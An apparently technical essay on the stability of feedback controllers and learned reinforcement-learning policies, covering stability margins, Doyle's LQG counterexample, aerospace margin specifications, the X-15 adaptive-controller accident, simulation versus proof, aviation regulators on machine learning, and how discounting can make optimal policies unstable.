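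The ECSS handbook gives the same calculation for satellites. The steady pointing error is the constant disturbance divided by the controller's static gain (its gain at zero frequency). An integral term makes that gain infinite, which removes the error. Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, note that integrated errors are not standard in reinforcement learning, which is one reason learned policies can settle off target.

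### Gain and phase margins

All the numbers so far hold only if the model is right. Margins measure how wrong the model can be before the loop becomes unstable. If the actuator turns out to be g times as strong as the model predicts, the scalar loop under u = −1.5x becomes x' = (2 − 1.5g)x, which is stable for g between 2/3 and 2, the loop's gain margins. There is a lower limit because the plant is unstable by itself and needs a minimum amount of feedback to stabilize it.

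Engineers usually state a gain g in decibels, as 20 log₁₀(g), so 6 dB is a factor of 2 and 3 dB is a factor of about 1.4.

Delay can be more dangerous than a wrong gain. If the measurement arrives one step late, so that the input is −1.5 times the previous state, the scalar loop is unstable, and no other gain stabilises it. Engineers measure a continuous-time loop's tolerance to delay as an angle. Feedback subtracts the measured output from the reference. A delay shifts a sine wave along its cycle, and after a shift of half a cycle, or 180°, the subtraction adds to the error instead of reducing it. If the wave also returns at its original size, it sustains itself. The phase margin is the extra shift that would bring the loop to this point.

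Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, work through the loop

L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10)

where s is now the frequency variable of a transfer function. The loop stays stable until the gain is 3.6 times its nominal value, about 11 dB. Its phase margin is 29.1°, at a frequency of 1.78 radians per second, which corresponds to an extra delay of about 0.29 seconds. A requirement of 6 dB and 30° would pass this loop on gain and fail it, narrowly, on phase.

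The gain and phase margins each measure tolerance to one kind of error, but a real plant usually differs from its model in gain and phase together. Seiler and colleagues show a seventh-order loop with a phase margin of 45° that remains stable for gains from 0.2 to 2.1 times nominal. Despite these margins, a small change in gain and phase together destabilises it, because L passes very close to −1, where 1/(1 + L) is infinite. They explain that hand-designed controllers were generally too simple to produce such a loop. Automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers, such as neural network policies, can improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to combined errors.

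The disk margin covers combined errors in gain and phase. It is the largest disk of complex numbers containing 1 for which the loop stays stable when multiplied by any number in the disk. For example, a disk that reaches from 0.5 to 2 on the real axis allows the gain to halve or double, or the phase to shift by up to 37°, along with every combination inside the disk.

### Optimal control without margins

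For continuous-time plants with one input, LQR with full-state feedback automatically has good stability margins. The loop remains stable when its gain is multiplied by any number above 1/2, and the phase margin is at least 60°. The guarantee is weaker in discrete time, but the LQR policy from the first section, u ≈ −1.62x, still stabilises x' = 2x + u over a wide range of gains, from about 0.62 to 1.85 times the nominal value.

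Most machines have sensors for only part of their state, so engineers usually estimate the full state with a Kalman filter. The filter runs a model of the plant in parallel and corrects its estimate whenever the measured output differs from the predicted output. Applying LQR to this estimate is called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. When the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, LQG achieves the lowest expected cost of any policy that uses the same measurements.

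Engineers had hoped that LQG would keep some of LQR's margins. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that it keeps none; the abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His counterexample has only two states:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂
rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u

The sensor measures x₁ with noise, and a random disturbance pushes both states equally. The cost charges q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and σ is the intensity of the disturbance. The optimal policy multiplies the sum of the estimated states by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects both estimates with gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now let the real actuator be m times as strong as the model assumes. One condition for stability is

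1 + (1 − m)df > 0

so m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, the product df is about 17.9, and an actuator 5.6% stronger than expected destabilises the loop. One that is 8% weaker does so as well, by a separate condition. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of about 0.01% is enough. Yet if the policy could measure both states directly, the same plant with q = 1 would be stable for every m above 0.47.

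The difference comes from the model inside the filter. When that model is exact, the estimation error dies out whatever the policy does. If the actuator is stronger than modelled, every input has a larger effect than the filter predicts. The resulting estimation error changes the next input, which creates more estimation error. High gains in the policy and the filter multiply around this loop, which is where the product df comes from.

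Doyle points out that the margins shrink as the penalty on control effort falls or the assumed disturbance grows, changes that designers had often thought would make a loop less sensitive. He also says that counterexamples with stable plants are easy to construct. He concludes that designers must test the margins of each LQG controller, as they did with older methods.

He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which gives up some optimality under the real noise but makes the controller much safer to install. In his example, if the designer sets q = 1 and assumes that a disturbance of intensity one million enters through the actuator, the loop tolerates an actuator about six times as strong as modelled.

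Doyle's theorem concerns LQG, but its lesson also applies to any policy that maximises a return on a single model. The return includes no penalty for failing on other plants unless training covers them.

### What written specifications require

The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (MIL-DTL-9490E, 2008) specifies performance requirements for the autopilots of piloted military aircraft. In smooth air, the attitude-hold function must keep pitch within 0.5° of the reference and roll within 1.0°, which limits the steady-state error. After a 5° disturbance, the aircraft must return to those limits within 3 seconds if it is highly manoeuvrable, such as a fighter, and within 5 seconds otherwise. In turbulence of a stated intensity, the root-mean-square deviation may reach 5° in pitch and 10° in roll.

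When the pilot selects a new heading, the aircraft may overshoot it by at most 1.5° with its flaps up. Less agile aircraft may not roll faster than 10° per second during the turn, so a designer cannot use violent manoeuvres to make them turn faster. Most automatic modes need a damping ratio of at least 0.3, which allows an overshoot of up to 37% under the second-order formula, so the separate limit in degrees is often stricter. For following the radio beam down to a runway, *MIL-DTL-9490E* allows a damping ratio of only 0.085 after the first overshoot, but limits that overshoot to 0.16° from the centre of the beam.

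This specification has been inactive for new designs since 2008. New aircraft use AS94900, an SAE standard for the same systems, which includes a table of required gain and phase margins. In US military practice, the required margins have traditionally grown with the frequency of the motion. At normal flying speeds, they are 4.5 dB and 30° below 0.06 cycles per second, 6 dB and 45° from 0.06 cycles per second to the first frequency at which the airframe bends, and 8 dB and 60° above that. Models become less accurate as frequency rises. Seiler and colleagues illustrate this with measurements from many hard disk drives, which match a simple design model at low frequencies but scatter widely in gain and phase at higher ones.

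Most spacecraft documents start from a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 30°. NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) recommend these values for a spacecraft's rigid-body motion, and NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022) describes them as best practice for rockets. The last column of the table below gives the margins required when the plant's parameters differ from their nominal values.

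| Source | Nominal margins | Margins with varied parameters |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Goddard, spacecraft | 6 dB, 30° | not stated separately |
| NASA, launch vehicles | 6 dB, 30° | 3 dB, 20° |
| ECSS, example requirement | 6 dB, 30° | 3 dB, 15° |

Bending needs extra care because engineers model it poorly. NASA Goddard wants the loop gain at flexible modes to be no higher than −12 dB, a quarter of the gain at which an oscillation could sustain itself. None of these figures is absolute. Goddard permits smaller margins but asks the project to justify them. When a rocket's margins fall short, NASA recommends sensitivity studies and a comparison with alternative designs. It also lets engineers consider smaller margins after successful flights and tests that validate the model.

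The wording of a margin requirement matters as much as its numbers. ECSS calls the common requirement "The gain margin shall be better than 6 dB" extremely ambiguous. It might apply only to the nominal plant, with the 6 dB meant to absorb the uncertainty, or to every plant within the uncertainty range, which is much harder to meet and can lead to a different and more expensive design. The handbook's example therefore requires stability over the whole range of uncertain parameters, the full margins over an inner range, and the reduced margins over the rest.

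A specification can also be too strict. The handbook advises customers to leave bandwidth and static gain to the designer in most cases, and warns that excessive margins reduce performance. Its example is a rule that the loop must suppress every natural resonance by at least 6 dB. That rule is unnecessary if the stability margins already account for the resonances, and it would exclude the method that the French SPOT observation satellites use, which controls the phase of a resonance instead of its size.

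Some requirements include a probability, which determines how much evidence an engineer needs. To verify by random simulation, with 95% confidence, that an error stays within its limit in 95% of cases, ECSS requires 58 runs without a failure. For 99.73% of cases, it requires 1,108 runs without a failure, or 1,755 runs if one fails. Simulations can leave out effects such as sloshing fuel and structural vibration, according to the ECSS handbook, so even runs without a failure are evidence only about the simulated plant.

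## Why the guarantee is wanted before deployment

An engineer could install a controller that scored well in tests, watch how it behaves and correct it when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to set up a thermostat, because a house warms slowly and a cold bedroom does little harm. Faster and more dangerous machines are different, and the argument for proving stability beforehand runs as follows:

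1. An unstable loop can run out of control faster than a person can step in.
2. When it does, it can wreck the machine or injure people.
3. Tests before installation cover finitely many starting states, disturbances and running times.
4. A good test score therefore leaves open whether the loop fails under conditions that nobody tried, and an operator who meets such a failure on the real machine may have no time to correct it.

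### Faster than a pilot can react

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell and MIT, gave a lecture in 1989 on plants that are unstable without feedback. In the published version, *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) treats "unstable" as a synonym for "dangerous", because most dangerous uses of control involve plants that diverge too fast for manual control. His simplest example is a broomstick balanced upright on the hand. Its tilt grows like e^(pt), where p = √(g/length) and g is the acceleration of gravity. The tilt doubles about every quarter of a second for a four-foot stick and about every eighth of a second for a one-foot stick. Most people can balance the four-foot stick but struggle with the one-foot stick.

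The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had a growth rate p of 6 per second in some flight conditions, about the same as the one-foot stick. Without control, an error in its pitch would double every 0.12 seconds. If a pilot took half a second to respond, the error would grow to 20 times its original size in that time.

Feedback can stabilise such a plant, but it also amplifies disturbances at some frequencies, by an amount Stein calculates from Bode's integral. As in the previous section, feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by 1/(1 + L), where L is the loop gain. In a linear loop with one input and one output, the logarithm of this factor's size, integrated over all frequencies, equals π times the sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes. Reducing the effect of disturbances at some frequencies therefore increases it at others, and the increase is larger for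 a plant that diverges faster. Real hardware responds predictably only up to some frequency Ω, so the increase must occur below Ω. If the factor has the same size at all frequencies up to Ω, its lowest possible value is e^(πp/Ω).

For the X-29, Ω was about 40 radians per second, which gives 1.6. Stein's figure is about 1.75 because the aircraft also had to follow slow commands well. The best loop he could construct on this basis had a phase margin of 35°, below the 45° required by the military specification. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. Several design teams had used automated optimisation and discovered the problem only at the last moment. Reinforcement learning can't get around this limit either, since a smooth policy is approximately linear near its target.

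Stein calls the controllers of such aircraft "flight critical", meaning that if one fails, the pilot ejects or dies. Even the best electronics of the time failed about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so engineers installed several copies and let the majority overrule a faulty one. But every copy has the same design errors, which make them all fail together. The X-29 therefore carried three analogue backups with simpler control laws. For the same reason, running a learned policy on three computers protects against a broken computer but not against a flaw in the policy.

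### What test runs leave open

Suppose a policy completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability q in each run, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)^1000, which is 5% when q is about 0.003. The failure rate is therefore below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a machine could still fail about 30 times in 10,000 runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

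The bound applies only to the conditions that the tests sampled. A thousand runs from room temperatures between 60 and 70 °F give no bound on the failure rate from 40 °F. A fine grid of test points does not solve the problem for most machines, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *KCRL* (Lale, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for learning stabilising policies, gives the number of samples needed as (Γ/h + 1)^d, where d is the number of state variables, Γ reflects the size of the region and h is the largest allowed distance to a sample. If Γ is nine times h, a single robot joint with two state variables needs 100 points. Six joints have 12 state variables and need 10¹² points, which would take about 32 years at a thousand runs per second, even with the load and friction held fixed.

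Failures can also begin abruptly, just beyond the tested range. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, which limits how fast the control surfaces can move, the aircraft responds normally to small commands. Larger commands reach that limit, and a slight further increase makes the aircraft diverge. The clipped scalar loop of the second section similarly recovers from an initial error of 0.99 but diverges when the initial error is 1.01.

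Slow instability can also go undetected in a test. Suppose an error starts at 0.001 and grows by 0.1% per step, at 50 steps per second. After a 1,000-step test, which lasts 20 seconds, the error is still below 0.003, and sensor noise could easily hide it. After 10,000 steps, or a little over three minutes, it reaches about 22.

A score based on the squared error can even favour the unstable loop. Compare it with a practically stable loop whose error stays at 0.01 forever:

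| Total squared error | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error starts at 0.001 and grows 0.1% per step | 0.003 | about 240,000 |
| Error stays at 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The unstable loop wins the short test by a factor of about 30.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect lower down, so no single feedback gain suited the whole flight. One of the three X-15s carried a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. It used the highest gain that seemed safe at each moment, and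 its designers didn't need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The aircraft flew with this controller 65 times, and NASA judged it superior to the fixed-gain controllers for flights out of the atmosphere. However, the control surfaces could move no faster than 26° per second, and a large command could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation the controller used to adjust its gain. The gain then rose past the stability limit, and the surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one could leave no control over the other. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

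The pilot, Michael Adams, died on the 65th flight, on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. About three minutes later, Adams reported a spin. He came out of it in an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive controller began a sustained oscillation. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

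The controller was one cause among several. Barshi and colleagues blame management for not requiring environmental tests of the probe. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the possible control problems. Adams appears to have forgotten to disengage the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control. But Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's final destruction to loads from the oscillating control surfaces, and they say the controller was already known to be prone to oscillation near maximum gain. In NASA's slightly different 1971 account, the saturated controller could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, and these motions exceeded the aircraft's structural limits. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace flight accident to have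 killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

If all flights were alike, 64 flights without losing the aircraft would put the 95% upper bound on the loss rate at about 4.6%. But the flights differed, because this was the first high-altitude flight on which the crew operated that probe.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the flight in simulation. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With a model of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, entered a spin and showed the oscillation. An adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the same flight. One reconstruction can't establish their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern design. The 80% loss is their own assumption,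 and the simulation didn't reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. Their proof allows for a limit on how far the surfaces can deflect, whereas NASA's account emphasises the limit on how fast they could move.

### Proofs with a false assumption

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were globally stable. These controllers adjust their gains during operation so that the plant behaves like a reference model. The proofs covered plants with unknown coefficients, but they assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which measures how sluggishly the output follows the input at high frequencies. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed what can happen when that assumption is false, as it is for any physical plant with fast dynamics that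 the model omits.

The problem comes from the rule that adjusts the gains, which multiplies the tracking error by a measured signal and integrates the product over time. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a non-zero average. For two identical waves, for example, sin² averages one half. The integral then grows without limit, and so does the gain. A plant that satisfies the proof's assumption remains stable as this happens, but one with additional fast dynamics eventually becomes unstable.

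In their main example, the designer's model is the first-order plant 2/(s + 1). The actual plant multiplies this by

229/(s² + 30s + 229)

which is close to 1 for slow signals and adds a well-damped lag to fast ones. Rohrs and colleagues simulated it with various references and disturbances:

| Reference | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
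| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | appears to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | settles with an error for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the actual plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so feedback reinforces the error. The failures in the last two runs are harder to detect by testing, because the output looks steady while a gain inside the controller drifts towards the stability limit. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so a disturbance one-tenth as large takes 100 times as long to cause instability. A test with little noise could therefore end long before the controller fails.

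Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should consider these algorithms only where they could guarantee stable control by other means, such as switching to a known stable backup. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, accepted that the problem was real and suggested remedies, which he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data". The controller can monitor whether the reference varies enough to reveal the plant's behaviour and, if it doesn't, add small test signals or stop adapting.

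Later work repaired some of the proofs. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem. It proposes a solution for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

### Objections to requiring a proof

An obvious objection is that a proof holds only for a model. The Rohrs example supports this objection, as does Doyle's LQG example, in which an optimal controller lost stability when the actuator was 5.6% too strong. In his lecture, Stein himself criticised an "increasing worship of abstract mathematical results" among control researchers at the expense of physical consequences.

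A proof is still useful when engineers can check its assumptions. The scalar loop x' = 2x + u with u = −1.5x is stable if the actuator has between 2/3 and 2 times its modelled strength. An engineer can measure the actuator to check whether it falls in that range, but a thousand runs without failure on one actuator would not reveal the range. The adaptive controllers of the 1970s lacked this advantage because their proofs depended on fast dynamics that no one could model completely.

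Another objection is that many industrial loops run without any formal proof. They commonly use PID control, which sets the input from the error, its integral and its rate of change. A traditional way to tune it is to raise the gain until the loop oscillates and then reduce it. Dydek and colleagues used a method of this kind for the outer loop of their X-15 simulation. This is often good enough for a plant that is stable on its own and slow enough for an operator to take over. Requiring a Lyapunov function there would add work for little benefit, and the case for a proof is much weaker than on an X-29. But a neural network has many more parameters than a PID controller's three gains, and it can respond quite differently in states between those that engineers have tested.

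The hardest objection to answer is that massive simulation may be better evidence than a proof, because a simulator can include friction, delays and saturation that would make a proof intractable. The X-15 programme gives this view some support. Before the first flight, engineers connected the adaptive controller to a ground simulator with a full-size copy of the aircraft's control system. They found oscillations caused by slack in the linkage, which had been much smaller on the F-101 fighter used for earlier tests. The simulator also revealed the mechanism of the accident years before it happened. Large commands required the control surfaces to move faster than they could, and NASA recognised that this could lead to loss of control in some conditions.

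But a simulator is also a model, and test data may not be enough to get it right. In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht notes that engineers generally can't switch off a robot's low-level controllers to measure the robot by itself, and that data from a closed loop don't determine the plant. In the scalar example, the plants x' = 2x + u and x' = 3.5x + 2u both give x' = 0.5x when u = −1.5x, so their recorded trajectories are identical. If the simulator uses the first and the real plant is the second, a new policy, u = −1.2x, shrinks the error by 20% per step in the simulator but increases it by 10% per step on the machine.

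Recht says that nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be. A crude one is sometimes enough, and he mentions a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a more detailed one. When engineers are unsure of the plant, they often train on many randomly varied simulators, which produces a policy that works well on average. But Recht warns that varying each error independently can make a loop look stable when certain combinations of errors would destabilise it.

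Simulation is better than proof at finding failures that a simplified model leaves out. A proof can rule out failures across a range of states and plants, provided the real machine lies within that range. It makes sense to want both for a plant that can kill someone in seconds. Some newer certificates combine the two by using sampled runs to derive a stability claim that holds with a stated probability.

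### Stability first or score first

According to Dydek and colleagues, adaptive control began as a search for better performance, and researchers turned to provably stable designs after "sobering lessons" about the trade-off between performance and stability. Vernade and colleagues report that thousands of papers on adaptive control since the 1990s have concentrated on constructing Lyapunov functions.

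Reinforcement learning developed around benchmark scores, and a policy for the Half-Cheetah can rank highly without a stability proof. This is sensible for most of the research, because a simulated robot that falls over wastes only computing time and the next episode starts from a fresh state. A common score also lets researchers compare very different algorithms. Many tasks, such as running over rough ground, have no fixed target at which to prove stability in the usual sense.

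The two approaches conflict when developers move a policy from the simulator to a real system. Recht describes a software culture in which developers deploy a system, see what goes wrong, improve the simulator and try again. He says this "drives the old control theorists mad", but concedes that it has worked well so far. It works best where failures do little harm and developers can correct each one before the next.

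Stability matters more in power grids, where unstable voltage is costly. Lale and colleagues tested learned voltage controllers on a grid model, using real solar and electricity-demand data. Their method, which adds a stability condition to training, stabilised the model under all the operating conditions they tried, whereas standard reinforcement learning often failed. They wrote in 2023 that the lack of stability guarantees "currently prevents" the use of reinforcement learning on real-world problems. Learned controllers have run on some real machines, so this claim was too broad, but the lack of guarantees is a common obstacle where instability is costly.

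### What aviation regulators ask

Aviation regulators require evidence before a system enters service, and they are still working out what evidence to require for machine learning. In slides on its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed during operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A neural network trained in simulation and then frozen belongs to the first group, while a controller that keeps adjusting itself in flight, as the MH-96 did, is closer to the second. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports the FAA's warning that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken their original safety profile.

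The roadmap's principles include using existing regulation as far as possible, and applicants must demonstrate that they comply, even if their controller is learned. Yet the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Applicants therefore need another way to show that a learned controller meets established safety requirements.

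The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a response to the EU's AI Act. The notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a later extension is to cover reinforcement learning. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation regulation.

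EASA has drafted a third issue of its AI concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning. The draft also addresses "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation, so there may be nobody on board to take over if the controller fails.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a U.S. government report on research from 2021 to 2024, describes great potential for machine learning in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but finds that engineers are still unsure how to certify it with confidence.

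## How discounting can make the optimal policy unstable

An applicant who has to show that a learned controller is stable can't always use the value function from training as proof. Actor-critic algorithms learn a value function alongside the policy, and in LQR without discounting, the optimal value function with its sign reversed is a Lyapunov function, which proves stability. But most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, and with discounting, the sign-reversed value function may not be a Lyapunov function. For some plants, the policy with the highest discounted return is unstable, so even an algorithm that finds the optimal policy would produce an unstable loop.

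### The value function as a Lyapunov function

Let c(x, u) be the cost of one step and V(x) the lowest total cost from state x, which is the optimal value function with its sign reversed. Without discounting, the Bellman equation is V(x) = c(x, u) + V(x'), where u is the optimal input. Rearranging it gives

V(x') − V(x) = −c(x, u)

so V falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step. Take the plant x' = 2x + u with cost x² + u². From x = 1, the first step of the optimal policy costs 3.62, and V drops from 4.24 to 0.62. If every state other than the target costs something, V falls everywhere except at the target, as Lyapunov's proof requires.

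With discounting, the Bellman equation becomes V(x) = c(x, u) + γV(x'). Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, rearrange it to

V(x') − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − c(x, u)] / γ

The new term, (1 − γ)V(x), is a weighted average of the current cost and all future costs, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step and add up to 1. V therefore falls only when the current cost exceeds this average. If the state is drifting away from the target, later costs are higher than the current one, and V can rise. *Stabilization Learning* concludes that the discounted equation alone guarantees neither boundedness nor local stability.

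### A plant that doubles at every step

The same one-state plant shows how an optimal policy can be unstable. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, use it as their first example. Suppose again that the lowest cost from x is px². The Bellman equation is now

px² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + γp(2x + u)²]

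Write y for γp. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2yx/(1 + y), so the closed loop is x' = 2x/(1 + y). Substituting this input back into the equation and multiplying by γ gives

y² + (1 − 5γ)y − γ = 0

The state converges only if 2/(1 + y) is below 1, so y must exceed 1. The positive root of the equation grows with γ and equals 1 when γ = 1/3, so the optimal policy stabilises the plant only for γ above 1/3.

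| γ | Optimal input | Factor on the state per step | State after 10 steps from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.62x | 1.38 | 25 |
| 1/3 | −x | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | −1.58x | 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | −1.62x | 0.38 | 0.00007 |

At γ = 0.2, the state grows by 38% per step under the optimal policy, and the cost of a step grows by 91%. Discounting multiplies the cost by a further 0.2 at each step, so each discounted cost is 0.38 times the one before, and the total from x = 1 is 2.24. The policy u = −1.5x, which halves the error at every step, costs 3.42, and every linear policy that stabilises the plant costs more than 2.5. More data or a larger network would only bring a learner closer to the unstable optimum.

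Multiplying the state and input at step t by γ^(t/2) turns the discounted LQR problem into an undiscounted one for a damped plant, in which √γA and √γB replace A and B. The optimal policy stabilises the damped plant, but the real state can still grow by any factor below 1/√γ per step. At γ = 0.2, the damped version of the example is x' = 0.89x + 0.45u, which is stable without control. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) derives the continuous-time version and interprets discounting as controlling a more stable plant.

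They also point out that the equation has other solutions. The quadratic for y also has a negative root. Without discounting, this root gives p ≈ −0.24 and the closed loop x' ≈ 2.62x, which diverges. Anyone solving the problem by hand would discard it because the total cost can't be negative, but an algorithm that only reduces the error in the Bellman equation can converge to it. For linear plants with n states, under standard conditions, You and colleagues prove that the equation has at least (2n choose n) solutions, of which only one stabilises the undiscounted loop. With 12 states, there are at least 2.7 million solutions. To address this, they represent V with a network that can't produce negative values.

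No single choice of cost keeps the discounted optimum stable for every plant. Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, consider plants with two states, one of which doubles at each step without control while the other vanishes. They show that for any positive definite cost matrices and any γ below 1/4, some input matrix B makes the discounted optimum unstable even though a stabilising policy exists. An engineer who knows B can still choose a cost for which the discounted optimum is stable.

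### Stability lost and regained

The one-state example suggests that stability improves steadily as γ rises. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give a counterexample with two states:

x₁' = −0.97x₁ + 2u
x₂' = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u

The cost is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². This plant is stable without control, and its errors eventually shrink by 3% per step. Under the optimal policy, the closed loop is stable when the discount factor γ is below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable above 0.12. At γ = 0.05, the optimal input is about 0.133x₁ + 0.017x₂, and the error eventually grows by 2.6% per step.

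At γ = 0, later costs don't count, so the best input is zero and the plant settles by itself. At a slightly larger γ, it is worth reducing the cost of the next step or two, but the inputs that do so destabilise this plant. Above γ = 0.12, later costs have enough weight that the optimal policy is stabilising again. A designer who finds that the loop is stable at one small γ therefore can't assume that it will be stable at a somewhat larger one.

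The simplest test of stability is whether V falls at every state, which happens when c(x, u) always exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). In this example, the test passes only when γ is at least 0.97, although the loop is already stable when γ is just above 0.12. With one state variable, V falls whenever the error shrinks, so the test passes exactly when the loop is stable, but with two or more, a stable loop can pass through states where V temporarily rises.

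de Brusse and colleagues propose a weaker condition that accepts every γ from 0.30. With V = xᵀPx, it reads

Q + γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP − (1 − γ)P ≻ 0

To prove that this is sufficient, they assume that some mode of the closed loop doesn't shrink and derive a contradiction, without constructing a Lyapunov function.

They also give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Let M be the matrix of the closed loop, so that x' = Mx, and let K be the optimal gain. The loop is stable exactly when there is a symmetric matrix X with

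γP + X ≻ 0 and Q + KᵀRK − (1 − γ)P + X − MᵀXM ≻ 0

The first inequality makes the corrected function xᵀ(γP + X)x positive away from the target, and the second makes it fall at every step, so the loop is stable. Conversely, every stable linear loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀSx, and X = S − γP then meets both conditions. The condition misses no stable loop because X may be negative in some directions, whereas earlier methods added only corrections that were never negative. In the example, the condition identifies the unstable interval from 0.02 to 0.12.

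De Brusse and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer who knows M can check its eigenvalues instead. They want conditions based on V because a learner may have an estimate of V and could use it to certify stability. But their exact condition also contains M, so the learner would need the closed-loop dynamics, or an estimate of them, as well.

Stability tests are often conservative. The optimal policy stabilizes the doubling plant when γ is above 1/3, but the test that Postoyan and colleagues derived from matrix inequalities accepts only γ above 0.809. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) lowers this bound to 0.623 by letting the Lyapunov function rise at one step, provided that a weighted average of its values over the next two steps is below its current value. Averaging over more steps brings the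 bound closer to 1/3.

### Repairing the policy at a fixed discount

If the optimal policy is unstable and γ cannot be changed, the designer can look for a stabilising policy with only a slightly higher discounted cost. De Brusse and colleagues give two ways to compute one with convex optimisation, for which reliable solvers exist. The first finds a stabilising gain with the lowest guaranteed bound on the cost from a chosen starting state. The second looks for a stabilising gain as close as possible to the optimal one. In their example, the second method raises the discounted cost by less than 0.1%, compared with up to 30% for the first.

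Their third method modifies policy iteration, the evaluate-and-improve cycle of dynamic programming. It starts from a stabilising gain and computes the usual improvement at each round, but moves only a fraction of the way towards it, small enough that the new gain also stabilises the plant. The discounted cost never rises from one round to the next.

All three methods need A and B. The small increase in cost is also limited reassurance, because the discounted cost is barely affected by slow divergence or slow convergence. In the doubling plant at γ = 0.2, the optimal input is −0.62x, and the nearest stabilising inputs are slightly stronger than −x. Their discounted cost is only about 12% above the optimum, but they barely shrink the error and leave almost no margin for a weak actuator. A designer who repairs a policy this way still has to check its settling time and margins.

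### The case for keeping the discounted objective

Setting γ to 1 would restore the Lyapunov argument, but discounting has practical advantages. Moldenhauer and colleagues point out that when noise never dies out, the undiscounted cost of every policy can be infinite, so the costs can't be used to choose between policies. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) notes that discounting also makes the Bellman update a contraction. For bounded costs, each update of the value estimate at all states multiplies its largest error by at most γ. Shrinking the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 updates at γ = 0.9, and the bound rises to 459 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999.

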